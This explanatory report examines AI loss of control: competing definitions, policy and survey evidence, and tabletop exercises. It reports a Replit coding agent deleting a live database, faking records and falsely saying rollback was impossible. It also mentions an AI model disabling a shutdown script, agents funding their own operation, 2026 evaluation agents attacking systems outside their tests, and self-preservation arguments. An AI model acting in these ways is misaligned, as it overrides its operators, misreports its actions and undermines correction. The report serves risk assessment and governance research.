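# AI loss of control as a risk category: definitions, gaps in understanding and methods of assessment

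## Loss of control and the basic terms of risk assessment

AI loss of control is the risk that an AI system goes beyond the limits people have set for it and that those responsible can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the result. Governments, AI companies and researchers treat it as a separate category from misuse and ordinary unreliability when they assess general-purpose AI. General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Concern has grown with the spread of AI agents, which use software tools to act over many steps with limited human input and can delete a file or send a payment before anyone has looked at the plan.

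*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system "diverges from authorized constraints" so far that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" outcomes that nobody wanted or intended.

An authorised constraint is a limit on a system's actions, access or goals, set by someone entitled to set it. A company may tell a coding agent not to alter a database, or it may withhold the password. Both are constraints, but only withholding the password still works if the agent disregards its instructions.

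Divergence means any departure from such a limit, whatever the cause. A programming fault or an ambiguous instruction can produce it. The cause researchers discuss most is misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a misaligned system may stay under control if the safeguards around it are strong enough, so misalignment does not by itself amount to loss of control.

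The operator's inability to correct the outcome is the most important part of the definition. Preventing an outcome means stopping it before it happens, constraining it means keeping it from spreading, and reverting it means putting things back as they were. Most naturally read, the definition requires all three to fail, so an operator who fails to prevent a mistake but can still undo it has had an accident without losing control. The web page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* opens with a shorter version that includes the divergence but omits the failed correction, and gives the full definition further down. Taken literally, the shorter version would count a chatbot that ignores a word limit as a loss of control, just like a system nobody can switch off.

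Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at IST retell a software accident from 2025 that illustrates the difference. A coding agent from the company Replit was working on a live product during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the running software. Despite explicit and repeated instructions to change nothing, it deleted the production database, generated over 4,000 fake user records that masked the deletion, and falsely reported that a rollback to the earlier data was impossible. The false report delayed the recovery, but people discovered the fabrication, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated and quickly contained.

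The agent diverged badly, but the operator could still correct the result. If the report about the rollback had been true, the company would have lost its data for good, a serious harm, yet someone could still have ended the agent's session and withdrawn its access. The incident would have met the full definition only if those measures had also failed and the agent had kept acting, perhaps through credentials nobody knew it held, while the team could neither shut it out nor repair the damage. The false report matters for the same reason, because although it destroyed nothing, it kept people for a while from using a correction that worked.

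### Where the category meets misuse and malfunction

In misuse, a person has a harmful aim and the system helps to carry it out, but the user still controls the system. Ordinary malfunction is a failure to do the job properly, such as giving a wrong answer, losing a file or stalling halfway through a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science by an international group of experts, distinguishes such failures from loss of control by the capabilities required. Present systems sometimes produce outputs that conflict with people's intentions, but the report's loss-of-control scenarios would require a system with much greater capabilities that uses them to undermine oversight.

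Loss of control is harder to distinguish from misuse when someone wants control to fail. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how one motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might cede control by instructing it to resist interference and ignore all later requests, after which nobody, including that person, could command it. The 2026 edition lists possible motives, including malice, a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to AI systems. Nobody knows how common these motives are. A person can also give up control of a system without wishing harm on anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the deliberate release of highly autonomous agents as a route to loss of control. It cites the projects Conway and Moltbook as early signs, and reports that existing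 agents have even earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running.

A malfunction can develop faster than the people responsible can deal with it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see this pattern in accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where complex systems behaved in ways that left operators unable to intervene in time, despite extensive testing. Those systems had no aims of their own, and a faulty AI system could likewise meet every condition of the IST definition without deception or resistance. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability), and that this has long been possible. Assessors who wait for signs of hostile intent will miss such cases, but counting every glitch as loss of control would greatly overstate how often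 it occurs. They can instead check whether correction still works, which is usually easier to establish than what a system was "trying" to do.

### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, the system behaves in ways that undermine control, for example by concealing what it is doing, disabling a monitor or making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, which can happen even when the system does nothing unusual.

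The *International AI Safety Report* gives several reasons why people might stop overseeing AI systems. A system's decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check, or people may trust it so much that they no longer try. Competition adds pressure, because a firm that keeps human reviewers can fall behind one that has dropped them. Part of the case rests on research into automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contrary information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants doing an annotation task were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. In another study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. These findings make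 the mechanism credible, but both concern individuals doing narrow tasks. Applying them to institutions that become unable to overrule their own systems is an extrapolation, and the 2026 report calls such society-wide effects highly speculative.

According to the 2026 edition, active loss of control would require a combination of three factors. The first is capability, which is what a system can do. The second is propensity, which is how often the system does something it is capable of when it has the chance. A model might be able to copy itself to another server but never do so in thousands of opportunities. The third is the deployment environment: how critical the processes it affects are, what resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

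Researchers also divide active cases by whether a person designed or instructed the system to undermine control. Most work concerns the unintentional kind. Uuk and colleagues clarify that "unintentional" means only that no human intended it, and implies nothing about the AI. Their review leaves out passive cases, and the 2026 edition of the international report moves them to a chapter on human autonomy. The evidence on passive loss of control is therefore thin partly because researchers have mostly looked elsewhere.

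IST's definition fits active loss of control more closely than passive. If reviewers stop reading a system's decisions, the system may still stay within all its authorised constraints for years. On a strict reading of the definition, control has not been lost because the system has not diverged, even though the reviewers would no longer catch a divergence. Passive loss of control is easiest to understand as the decay of the means of correcting a system, which can go unnoticed until someone needs them.

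### Losing control of AI and losing control to AI

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use a thought experiment about the Soviet Union to draw another distinction, between losing control *to* a system and losing control *of* it. Citizens who at first supported Bolshevik promises of peace, land and workers' control lost control to the political system as they gradually ceded their property and freedom of speech to the party. Meanwhile, people lost control of the system itself as it developed behaviour that none of its participants fully controlled and its leaders came to maintain it mainly for its own sake.

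People lose control to AI when they surrender decisions to it or cannot resist what they do not fully understand. They lose control of AI when a system gets past its safety and security measures, for instance by replicating itself or connecting to outside networks without authorisation.

Losing control "of" AI and losing control "to" AI overlap with active and passive loss of control, but active and passive describe how control fails, while "of" and "to" describe whether people lose command over a machine or power over their own affairs. One loss can occur without the other. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that computer viruses have long been able to proliferate almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. People lost control of that software without surrendering any authority to it. Conversely, a ministry's staff might no longer be able to do or judge the work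 that an AI system does for them. Officials would then be afraid to switch the system off, even though it obeyed every instruction and they could switch it off at any time.

Loss of control to AI is likely to be slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes gradual changes through which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods, summarises a related distinction between a quick, overt takeover and a build-up of weaknesses that ends when some event triggers the loss of control. The Soviet comparison illustrates these ideas but is not evidence for them, because the party's members had their own interests and a police force to protect them, and it is disputed whether AI systems would acquire anything equivalent.

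### The steps of a risk assessment

A risk assessment estimates how severe a possible harm would be and how likely it is. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) call this its primary goal and add that the results are used to rank risks and to show whether they cross thresholds that demand action. Assessing loss of control takes six steps, which the coding agent can illustrate.

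1. Define the event. The assessor states which system, whose control and which outcomes count, for example changes to live data that the team can neither stop nor undo.
2. Identify hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough circumstances, leads to a loss, such as an agent that can delete live data without anyone's approval.
3. Grade severity. This covers how many people an event would harm and how badly, together with its persistence, meaning how hard the course of harm is to interrupt.
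4. Estimate likelihood. The assessor asks whether the agent could evade correction, how often it would do so given the chance, and how often its deployment gives it that chance.
5. Monitor. An indicator is a behaviour, specified in advance, that would suggest progress towards loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. "False reports to the operator" could be an indicator; the Replit agent's statement about the rollback is then an indication. A warning level is a step on a published scale that sums up the indications so far.
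6. Decide. Someone with authority compares the results with a threshold and acts, perhaps by withdrawing the agent's permission to delete.

In practice people repeat these steps, since an indication may reveal a hazard that nobody had listed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as a cycle in which identification and analysis feed into mitigation and governance.

Likelihood is the hardest term to estimate, because an event that has not happened has no observed frequency. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including deception and self-replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They state that this rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Decisions sometimes have to be made without a better estimate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a five per cent probability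 of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat loss of control as a security priority. The five per cent is hypothetical, and the argument depends mostly on the extreme severity of the outcome. A sceptic who puts the probability at one in a million can accept this reasoning and still not consider loss of control a security priority.

### A short history of the idea

The fear that machines will escape human control is older than computers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing cited when he raised the subject. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the fear its modern form in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual task, including the design of machines, so that each generation would build a better one. Good wrote that it would be the last invention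 people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Later writers explained why such a machine might not be docile. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) holds that a system can be highly intelligent without having good values, so greater capability does not guarantee better behaviour. Almost any final goal also gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell saw the danger in a system's competence, because a very capable system that optimises for the wrong objective can do catastrophic harm without any ill will. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the argument with a machine whose sole goal is to fetch coffee. The machine has an incentive to make itself hard to switch off, because it cannot fetch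 coffee when it is off.

Mathematical models give this reasoning limited support. Some wrongly assume that every way a system might generalise from its training is equally likely, and many rely on the notion of an AI system's "goals", which researchers cannot yet observe directly in general-purpose models.

The idea entered official documents in 2025. In January, the *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 33 governments, defined loss of control scenarios. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to compliance with the EU's AI Act, made loss of control one of four systemic risks that require assessment. In September, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that named it among the incidents the Department of Energy might have to evaluate. The official wordings differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues concluded in *The Loss of Control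 Playbook* (2025) that AI systems already on the market could plausibly fall under the European definition, but hardly under that of the international report.

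## Where policymakers, developers and researchers see the risk differently

Loss of control now appears in laws and company policies, but it is doubtful that the people who write and apply them mean the same thing by it. In their February 2026 paper for IST, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described "significant gaps" in how policymakers, the AI industry and safety researchers "understand, anticipate, and perceive this risk". They present this as one problem, but the three verbs describe different gaps, each of which needs its own evidence. People understand the risk if they can say what would count as loss of control and how it might happen. They anticipate it if they know which warning signs to expect and have a plan for them. Their perception of it is how real and how serious they think it is. An official could be very alarmed by the risk while knowing almost nothing about how it would arise.

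The paper draws mainly on four closed meetings that IST held between April and October 2025 with its working group on AI risk, whose members came from leading AI companies, safety research organisations, universities and AI policy. IST also interviewed AI researchers and engineers and ran two tabletop exercises, simulated crises in which players take on official roles and decide how to respond. These methods are reasonable for collecting expert opinion but weak for comparing groups, because IST did not ask policymakers and developers the same questions and compare their answers.

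### Understanding: what officials know

Members of the working group thought that developers and researchers were already working on the specifics of loss of control, while policymakers lacked a general awareness of what it was, let alone what it could lead to. Going by IST's description of the membership, most of the people who made this judgement were developers or researchers themselves, so it favoured their own side.

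The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran the exercises to test the group's assumption. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises revealed "a very real knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences of losing control. The published evidence for this gap is thin. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one exercise, held in Washington on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies. The symposium drew people from government, industry, academia and think tanks, but IST gives no breakdown of who took part in the exercise.

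After hearing about IST's research on AI risks, the players played US bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. As the scenario developed, they also faced signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at every intellectual task. They had to work out whether the intelligence was sound, what response would be proportionate, and how to contain whatever had happened.

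IST published no results showing what the players misjudged. It quotes one attendee, Peter Huang, who said that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and it concludes that current models of crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. Both remarks concern preparation, which could have been lacking even if the players fully understood loss of control. Any confusion among the players could have come from the foreign interference and the Chinese breakthrough as easily as from ignorance about AI. The claim that officials understand the risk less well than developers therefore rests on what participants reported and on IST's impressions.

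Some evidence suggests that policymakers do not simply lack awareness of the risk. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes it as a focal point for legislators and regulators by November 2025, and lists California's Senate Bill 53 alongside the federal bill and the European code. Someone involved in drafting each of these knew the idea well enough to write it down, though a legislature can adopt a term that most of its members could not explain.

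A later survey gives a better view of officials' own opinions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 US national security professionals, whom IST surveyed between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent were current or former US government employees. Many thought their own community was behind. In free-text answers, they mentioned a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and described policymakers as poorly equipped to separate "promotional hype from technical reality". Some thought the community overestimated AI in some areas and underestimated it in others, which is a different problem from being unaware of the risk.

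IST recruited the respondents through professional networks, and more than 93 per cent of them had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. They may well be right about their less specialised colleagues, but the survey cannot show how much an ordinary official knows. The work received support from the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Tkeshelashvili had also drawn the conclusion before the survey began, saying at the project's launch that security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*.

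Other work suggests that briefing officials cannot settle some questions about loss of control, because experts themselves disagree on the answers. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards might interact with those capabilities, or which warning signs were best. They recommended that governments and developers begin by agreeing on a definition.

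### Anticipation: who would notice, and what they would do

The evidence that governments and companies are unprepared is stronger, because several groups reached that conclusion in different ways. Somani and colleagues divide the problem into detection, escalation and containment.

Detection depends mostly on developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Independent evaluators do little checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and people can modify and run open-source models without the developer monitoring them.

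Companies' published safety frameworks do not share a consistent approach to escalation, the step from noticing something to treating it as an emergency. There are also no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An engineer who sees an agent copying credentials might tell a manager, who might or might not tell the government, and neither would have a clear rule to follow.

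Containment relies partly on ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls and malware detection. Somani and colleagues regard these as essential but possibly insufficient. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, so delays in detection and escalation make containment harder. These gaps concern laboratories at least as much as the state. The researchers recommend escalation protocols that developers rehearse regularly, fast containment measures and protection for whistleblowers, and ask governments to consider mandatory incident reporting.

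In another RAND project, people tried to handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise for ten to sixteen players, who acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, they faced a massive cyberattack that the government could not trace. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. The agents had no known motive and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide.

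The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China wanted measures that were incompatible with those favored by players who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI agent. A threat of retaliation, for example, may deter a government but not a program scattered across thousands of machines. Many players also thought that the United States lacked the means to respond, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said that the country had neither such a plan nor the capabilities to carry it out. They also noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies and that the government would need information from the owners of affected networks.

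Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to bring out what players felt they needed, and it does that well. It provides no evidence about how likely the crisis is, because the scenario assumed that the agents had escaped and multiplied. No one tested whether the plan the players wanted would have worked.

European officials had similar difficulty with a different scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor let anyone download an equally capable model with few safety constraints,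 so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved much.

The exercise dealt with misuse, so its findings apply only partly to loss of control, but two seem likely to carry over. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. They also had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model themselves and depended on the developer's account of its risks. The exercise also revealed a political obstacle, because acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance and turning on a company the state regarded as a strategic asset. A government in that position has a reason to respond slowly even if its officials understand the technology.

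Germany, France and the Netherlands are rich countries with large civil services. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that states with fewer resources would detect failures even later. Systems there are less likely to undergo continuous evaluation, adversarial testing or independent verification, and war or political instability weakens oversight further, so deceptive or manipulative behaviour could go unnoticed for a long time. They imagine an AI system that distributes humanitarian aid and learns to favour quick deliveries because speed is easy to measure. It serves accessible towns well but neglects people who are harder to reach, and nobody notices because nobody checks who goes without aid.

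The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about institutions and an invented case. The aid system is closest to passive loss of control, since officials could presumably correct the pattern but lack the means to notice it. The European exercises suggest that richer governments share a milder form of this weakness, because they too lacked an independent way to examine the model.

The professionals in the IST survey had little confidence that anyone would manage a loss of control well. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could detect that an agent had exceeded its limits, intervene, and restore safe behaviour. Forty-eight per cent answered "It depends entirely on implementation", and 26 per cent thought it difficult or impossible. In free-text answers, respondents broadly agreed that no framework, threshold or process exists for turning a warning sign into a decision.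 One expected warning signs but doubted that people would be ready for the larger event that followed.

Survey respondents were evenly divided on whether there would be reliable warning signs before an AGI-like system arrived, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical. In the survey's foreword, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan treat this as disagreement over whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. That reads too much into the answers, because AGI could arrive without anyone losing control of it, and people could lose control of a much weaker system. A respondent could therefore expect clear signs of AGI but none of a loss of control, or the reverse.

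Some governments have begun to address the gap in detection with incident-reporting laws. The Future Society, a non-profit that works with officials on AI emergencies, counts California, New York and the European Union as having such requirements. It adds that "reporting is not response", because no US federal plan sets out what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. A company could therefore meet its reporting duty, and the official who receives the report would still have no procedure to follow.

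### Perception: science fiction and false alarms

Analysts worry that people make two opposite errors about the risk. One is to dismiss it as fiction. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that AI policy circles often treat loss of control as speculation, closer to science fiction than to an ordinary risk. They concede that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist", unlike evidence of its potential for malicious use. This partly explains the dismissal, since they say the lack of evidence makes it difficult for people without technical training to picture the risk or recognise its signals.

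Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has expressed a similar view to officials. In July 2025 he said that loss of control was "kind of like the sci-fi movie" and that it worried him less than a hostile actor obtaining superintelligence first, although he called it a very grave concern if it happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found a similar ordering when they surveyed security professionals a year later. Asked to rank the main threats from AI to US national security, 72 per cent of respondents put misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 39 per cent included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems.

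These respondents ranked the risk second or third but did not dismiss it. Their median estimate was a 33 per cent probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. Some thought loss of control relatively improbable, or argued that people could still manage systems that have no will of their own. Others considered it among the most serious and underrated risks. The respondents' answers vary too widely to be treated as a single official view.

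The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreported the figure. It stated that 33 per cent of respondents expected AI to pass beyond human control within ten years, but 33 per cent was the median probability respondents gave. The release's wording implies that two thirds of respondents did not expect this to happen, when 87 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or higher. Readers should check whether a survey figure about loss of control is a probability or a share of respondents.

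Broader surveys do not settle the matter. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite in their February paper, ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" thirtieth over two years but fifth over ten. Respondents expect trouble from AI in the long run, but the category is so broad that someone could have chosen it because of a different concern, without considering loss of control.

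In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said that some troubling behaviours had appeared in working products, where people often dismissed them as "glitches". It is hard to know how often this happens, since people who dismiss something as a glitch seldom record why.

The opposite error is to raise the alarm over minor faults. One respondent to the IST survey complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and so limited innovation. False alarms also make people less willing to listen to the next warning. The February paper by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues itself risks a false alarm by listing insecure code from AI coding assistants among the documented signs of progress towards loss of control. The underlying research found security vulnerabilities in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. That is a real problem for anyone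 who uses the code, but a familiar one that a reviewer can find and repair. A reader who sees it listed alongside a model disabling a shutdown script may conclude either that disaster is near or that the whole list is inflated.

Ritika Verma, a co-author of the February paper, said in the same interview that policymakers need to ask for the critical information but do not need to master the technical details. They might ask whether the system's instructions could reasonably have led it to do what it did, and whether people could still correct it. A developer should be able to answer such questions about any serious incident, and an official can judge whether an answer is complete without much technical knowledge.

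### The incidents of 2026 and the change in tone

In July and August 2026, several incidents became known in which leading AI models breached their boundaries and acted against real systems. Some happened during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most experience of testing for such behaviour. The incidents are strong evidence against the view that laboratories are well informed about the risk and officials are not.

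Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that safety and security specialists already knew of these capabilities in theory. The laboratories understood what their agents might be able to do and were best placed to predict their behaviour, but did not foresee that the agents would use these capabilities in those particular tests, against targets outside the test environment. For assessment, this means that a developer's technical knowledge of its model is a reason to take its account of the model's abilities seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept its assurance that a given test or product is safe.

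It is less clear how much the agents' conduct reveals about the agents themselves. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what the evaluation instructions said, and how outsiders could tell real model behaviour from the effect of a badly specified test. They also found that the disclosures varied greatly in detail and rigour. If careless instructions explain part of what happened, the case for misalignment would be weaker, but confidence in the developers' foresight would not be restored, since they wrote the instructions.

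In their foreword, Reiner and Shanahan similarly told laboratories that they face more uncertainty than they have publicly admitted. They cited disagreement among the survey's respondents, whom they called the community closest to the technology. But IST chose those respondents for their national security experience, so their disagreement is poor evidence of what laboratory staff know or believe. The incidents support the conclusion much better.

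Before that summer, company leaders mostly spoke of control as an open question for the future. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said of AI models that "you don't truly know what they are capable of" until a million people are using them. That August, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked whether people could ensure they stayed in control as systems grew more autonomous. Some companies had also begun to prepare. In September 2025 Google DeepMind revised its safety framework to address models that might interfere with an operator's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

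US policy leaned towards speed. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to bring leading AI models to soldiers and intelligence analysts more quickly.

After the incidents, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from OpenAI, a group of state attorneys general instructed the company to preserve its records, and advocacy coalitions asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. These requests show that officials wanted facts about particular events and thought a company might be answerable for them, but not that they had come to accept loss of control as a risk in its own right, because a legislator could demand the same records after an ordinary data breach.

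The change was clearer inside the industry. In August more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that capabilities would rapidly outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Amodei and Hassabis had raised the question of control in general terms, but the signatories also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

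IST closed its survey on 15 July, before any of the incidents became public. When the survey was released in September, Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results, and she described the findings as a baseline. IST would have to repeat the survey with a comparable group to find out how far officials' views have moved since.

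## Choosing a definition

Several definitions of loss of control were already in use when Somani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that governments and developers agree on one. The same event can be a loss of control under one definition and a routine software fault under another, so two assessors who agree on every fact about a system can still report different risks. In California, and from January 2027 in New York, the definition's wording also affects which incidents a developer has to report.

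### The official wordings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead described scenarios with "no clear path to regaining control". The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, keeps that older phrase. Its 2025 definition, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote it in their study for Apollo Research, referred to "advanced AI systems such as AGI", while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* refers only to "advanced AI systems".

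Somani and colleagues at RAND define loss of control as situations in which oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

The other definitions come from lawmakers and regulators. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET explains. Stix and colleagues quote its definition of loss of control: the risk of people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

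California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" among the critical safety incidents that developers must report (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, but it does not define loss of control.

On the same day, U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A system meets the bill's definition of loss of control if it does any one of seven things: disobeys its instructions or programming, breaks its designers' or operators' rules, changes safety constraints without authorisation, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals nobody intended, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful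 to humanity". The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee that day, the last action listed by the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

New York has since followed California. Its governor signed an amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Kris Yotam's wiki entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the amended Act repeats California's wording on loss of control "causing death or injury". *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also describes the amendment as a move towards the Californian text.

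| Source | What must happen | Must control be hard to regain? | Which systems | Harm required | Passive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes, "extremely costly or impossible" | General-purpose AI | None stated | Treated in a separate chapter |
| Singapore Consensus 2025, quoted by Stix and colleagues | Systems operate outside human control | Yes, "no clear path" | Advanced AI "such as AGI" | None stated | Not mentioned in the defining sentence |
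| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Systems operate outside human control | Yes, "no clear path" | Advanced AI | None stated | Included |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Oversight fails to constrain the system | No | Autonomous, general-purpose AI | "Potentially catastrophic" consequences | Possible on a plain reading |
| EU Code of Practice, quoted by Stix and colleagues | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | General-purpose AI models | None stated | Depends on what "ability" means |
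| California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy | Undefined | Not stated | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Death or bodily injury | Not mentioned |
| U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 | Any of seven behaviours | No | Any AI system | Only in the seventh behaviour | Only if the system also misbehaves |

Differences of opinion explain only part of this variety. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international report, also sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus and chaired a working group on the safety chapter of the European code. The code's wording still differs sharply from that of the other two documents, probably because it serves a different purpose. The international report surveys what scientists know about extreme outcomes, while the code sets out what developers should look for in models they are about to sell.

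### No help from older fields

Aviation, nuclear power and defence have used the term "loss of control" for decades, so Stix and colleagues checked whether a definition from one of these fields could be used for AI. They found that definitions differ between the fields and often within them. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. Nuclear regulators use the term for a runaway chain reaction like the one at Chernobyl, but also for a licensed radioactive source that has gone missing. In defence, it can refer to an enemy seizing a weapon, to stolen information or to a mishap in air combat.

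Stix and colleagues concluded that neither the AI literature nor other industries have a common, clear definition of loss of control. They add that the older fields have not yet dealt meaningfully with a system that might itself drive the loss of control.

That conclusion seems right, though the older usage is helpful in one respect, because it allows for a temporary loss of control. If loss of control means leaving the intended flight path, a pilot who stalls and then recovers has still lost control for a while. The international and Singapore definitions exclude such cases because they make difficulty of recovery part of the term's meaning.

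### Where the definitions differ

Stix and colleagues noticed that the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" didn't make clear whether a very difficult and expensive recovery would count. The 2026 edition of the international report settles this by counting "extremely costly" recoveries, but it gives no figure for "extremely" and doesn't specify whose costs matter. A five-million-dollar recovery could ruin a small company but would be a tiny part of a national budget.

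*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the 2026 wording for emergency planning, reasoning that it covers only catastrophic or existential cases. The wording does not support that reading, because it concerns how hard it is to regain control and sets no minimum level of harm. A program that nobody can remove may do very little damage. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that cases where control cannot be regained will vary in severity and will not always end in catastrophe.

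Definitions also differ on how capable the system must be. Some of those Stix and colleagues reviewed tie loss of control to AI more intelligent than people, or to superintelligence. Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The international report's definition sets no level, but the accompanying text describes a system that can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and block countermeasures.

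Lawmakers have used the computing power needed to train a model as a substitute for its capability, presumably because companies can calculate it and officials can check it. But a capable model trained with less computing power is not covered. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, though it does not have to review the term "loss of control". The Senate bill uses the same computing threshold to decide which developers must submit to federal testing, but its definition of a loss-of-control scenario applies to any AI model, program or tool, however simple.

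Assessors would do better to leave capability out of the definition of loss of control. A system's capability affects how likely it is to escape control. If the definition also requires a certain level of capability, a developer can answer a report of an escaped agent by arguing that the agent was not advanced enough for the incident to count as loss of control.

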